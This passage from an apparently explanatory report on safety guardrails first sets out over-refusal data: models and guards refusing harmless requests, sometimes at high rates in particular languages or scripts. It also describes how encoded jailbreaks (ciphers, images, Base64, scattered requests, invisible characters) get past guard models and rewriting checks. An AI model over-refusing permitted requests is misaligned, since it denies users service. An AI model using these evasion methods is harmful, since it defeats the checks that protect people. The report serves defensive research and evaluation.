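Both views could be right. New abilities may add new primitives, which attackers then combine with old ones. Training on combinations could prepare a model for a familiar tactic written in a script it has only recently become able to read, but somebody would first have to notice that the model can read the script.

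### Rewriting inputs as plain text

A developer can also convert a request into a format where refusal already works. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the input as a plain English request without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the rewritten request.
3. If the main model refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input.

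A harmless request therefore needs two extra model calls, plus a check on whether the trial reply was a refusal. The researchers tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image-based request that had succeeded most often against that model. They compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia.

| System | Attack success | False positives on harmless requests |
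|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| The rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The two guardrails stopped about the same share of attacks, but NeMo had far more false positives. The 4-point rise that came with rewriting could be chance, because there were only 90 different harmless requests. The evidence also covers only one model and two image formats.

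This method fails when the rewrite leaves out the harmful part, because the original input then goes to a main model that may understand it. Broomfield and colleagues recommend using a rewriting model at least as capable as the main one, which is the same idea as safety-capability parity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, gave a similar approach a much harder test. The main model transcribed any text in images and restated the request plainly, and a guard model checked the result. They tried five guards and two open main models on 100 harmful requests in eleven encodings. A request counted as a success for the attacker if it got through in any encoding:

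$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in A} s_a(b)$$

B is the set of requests, A is the set of encodings, and s is 1 if request b succeeds in encoding a and 0 if it fails. This rate was about four times the usual average over encodings, because different requests succeeded in different encodings.

Without a guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded against one model and 94% against the other. With rewriting and the best guard, 68% and 70% still succeeded. The researchers then had the guard check the transcribed or encoded text as well as the plain version. Attack success fell to between 43% and 69%, but refusals of harmless requests rose in all ten pairings of guard and model. None of the 30 configurations brought attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. Tests on another 100 harmful requests gave similar results.

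The harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that look alarming, and one of the models refused or hedged on 60% of them even without a guard. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Their requests would still take more computation, since the full system made 2.2 times as many calls to the main model as a guard alone.

Whether rewriting helped depended on what the guard could read beforehand. Text-only guards blocked none of the requests in images until the main model transcribed them, and then blocked 67% to 90%. Transcription also raised the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked, by only 9 points for one guard but by about 70 for two others. Rewriting could hide the harm in requests written as program code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after the main model restated them in prose.

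An ordinary program can decode a known encoding exactly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that decoding Base64 before classification raised a small classifier's detection rate from 7% to 100% on 100 harmful requests. At the same threshold, the classifier missed all 60 requests tested with a different structure. A decoder takes little compute but works only on formats someone has already listed.

### Guards that read what the main model reads

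If a guard can read the format, the text doesn't need to be rewritten first. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained guards from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples for each category. The researchers varied these by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, and added attacks from an automated red team. They then trained one classifier to read requests and another to read replies as the main model produced them. The request classifier also learned to block attempts to set up a code for the reply.

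In automated tests about chemical weapons, the guarded system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without the guards. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of real users' requests and needed 23.7% more computation.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material for the main model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made no sense without the request. The new guard therefore reads each reply together with the conversation. The final version also uses a linear probe that checks the main model's activations for signs of harm and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

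| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

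The savings in computation are large, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker because the last figure comes from a single serious weakness in about 198,000 queries. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the older design's rate. The test was still demanding, and in about 1,700 hours no red-teamer found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

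The probe comes close to safety-capability parity by design, because it works from the main model's internal representations. But a probe trained mostly on ordinary text may not detect harmful content written in a cipher, even if the main model can decode it.

Separate guard models can have much larger gaps. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2% of harmful requests in any true cipher. Llama Guard blocked 85% of those written in full-width letters, a Unicode variant common in East Asian text, while WildGuard blocked none.

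As with a model's own refusals, the right fix depends on whether the guard detected the harm, and more labelled examples won't help a guard that never decodes the text. When invisible characters were inserted into the text, both guards passed some harmful requests even though their activations contained signs of harm. This happened with about 8% of the harmful requests for one guard and 7% for the other. For the ciphers, the researchers could not tell whether the guards had decoded the requests.

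A guard model can also fail by writing substantive content instead of a verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guard models did this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

### The cost to people who use these formats

Neither a guard nor a rewriting check that sends the original input to the main model can fix the over-refusal in format A, because both can only add refusals. The developer could instead let the model answer the rewritten request, though rewriting may lose details, or train the model on harmless examples in that format.

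Wrongful refusals deny some users a service that others get. Most English speakers can get around a refusal by rephrasing the question, but a Somali speaker asking about a child's medicine may have no other language to ask in. Someone who reads only one script can't retype a government letter in a different one.

Overall refusal rates can hide excessive refusals in a rare language or format. If one message in 100,000 uses a particular script and a guard blocks all such messages, the overall rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points. Developers should therefore report refusals of harmless requests separately for each language and format.

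Studies differ on whether models refuse more harmless requests in English or in smaller languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found more such refusals in Indian languages than in English in all 20 of its comparisons. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused around half of harmless requests, with no clear difference between English and African languages. However, they gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages, and such answers are no more useful to the user than a refusal. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

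### Retesting on formats left out of training

If the red team retests only the formats used in training, it can't tell whether the repair generalises. It needs to set some formats aside for testing before training begins, and to keep closely related formats in the same set, because a Caesar cipher with a shift of four is not a fair test for a model trained on a shift of three.

The red team should also keep some requests only for testing, because a retrained model might recognise ones it has already seen. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, the highest AUC for encoded requests fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when the researchers tested the probe on new requests.

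A good retest also separates the effect of covering more formats from the effect of adding more data. The developer could train several copies of a model with different additions to the safety training data, then test each copy on new requests in eight formats that the model can read but that its safety training didn't include. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Added training examples | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Δ |
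|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 6% | 0.46 |
| 8,000 in plain English | 55% | 7% | 0.48 |
| 8,000 in 4 formats | 63% | 21% | 0.42 |
| 8,000 in 16 formats | 78% | 12% | 0.66 |
| 2,000 in 16 formats | 75% | 12% | 0.63 |

In a hypothetical example, training on four formats raised refusals of harmful requests by 11 points, but the harm gap shrank because the model became more likely to refuse unfamiliar text in general. Spreading the same number of examples over 16 formats widened the gap, and a quarter as many examples over those 16 formats did nearly as well. Real results like these would be good evidence that coverage matters more than the amount of data.

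The number of unseen formats limits the precision of such a test. Training on 16 formats increased the average gap by 0.18 more than training on plain English did. If that advantage varies between the eight unseen formats with a standard deviation of 0.20, its 95% interval is about 0.18 ± 0.17. Sending more requests in each format would narrow the interval only a little, so the red team would do better to test more unseen formats. It should also repeat the plain-text tests, in case the new training has weakened refusals of plain-text requests.

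Once a developer changes the training in response to the results, the eight formats no longer count as unseen. The next model will probably be able to read some formats that the current one can't, and these may serve as replacements. They would also test the recombination hypothesis more severely than three months of attack papers did. If training on older formats keeps the harm gap wide in the newly readable ones, new abilities may bring fewer new weaknesses than Wei and colleagues feared.
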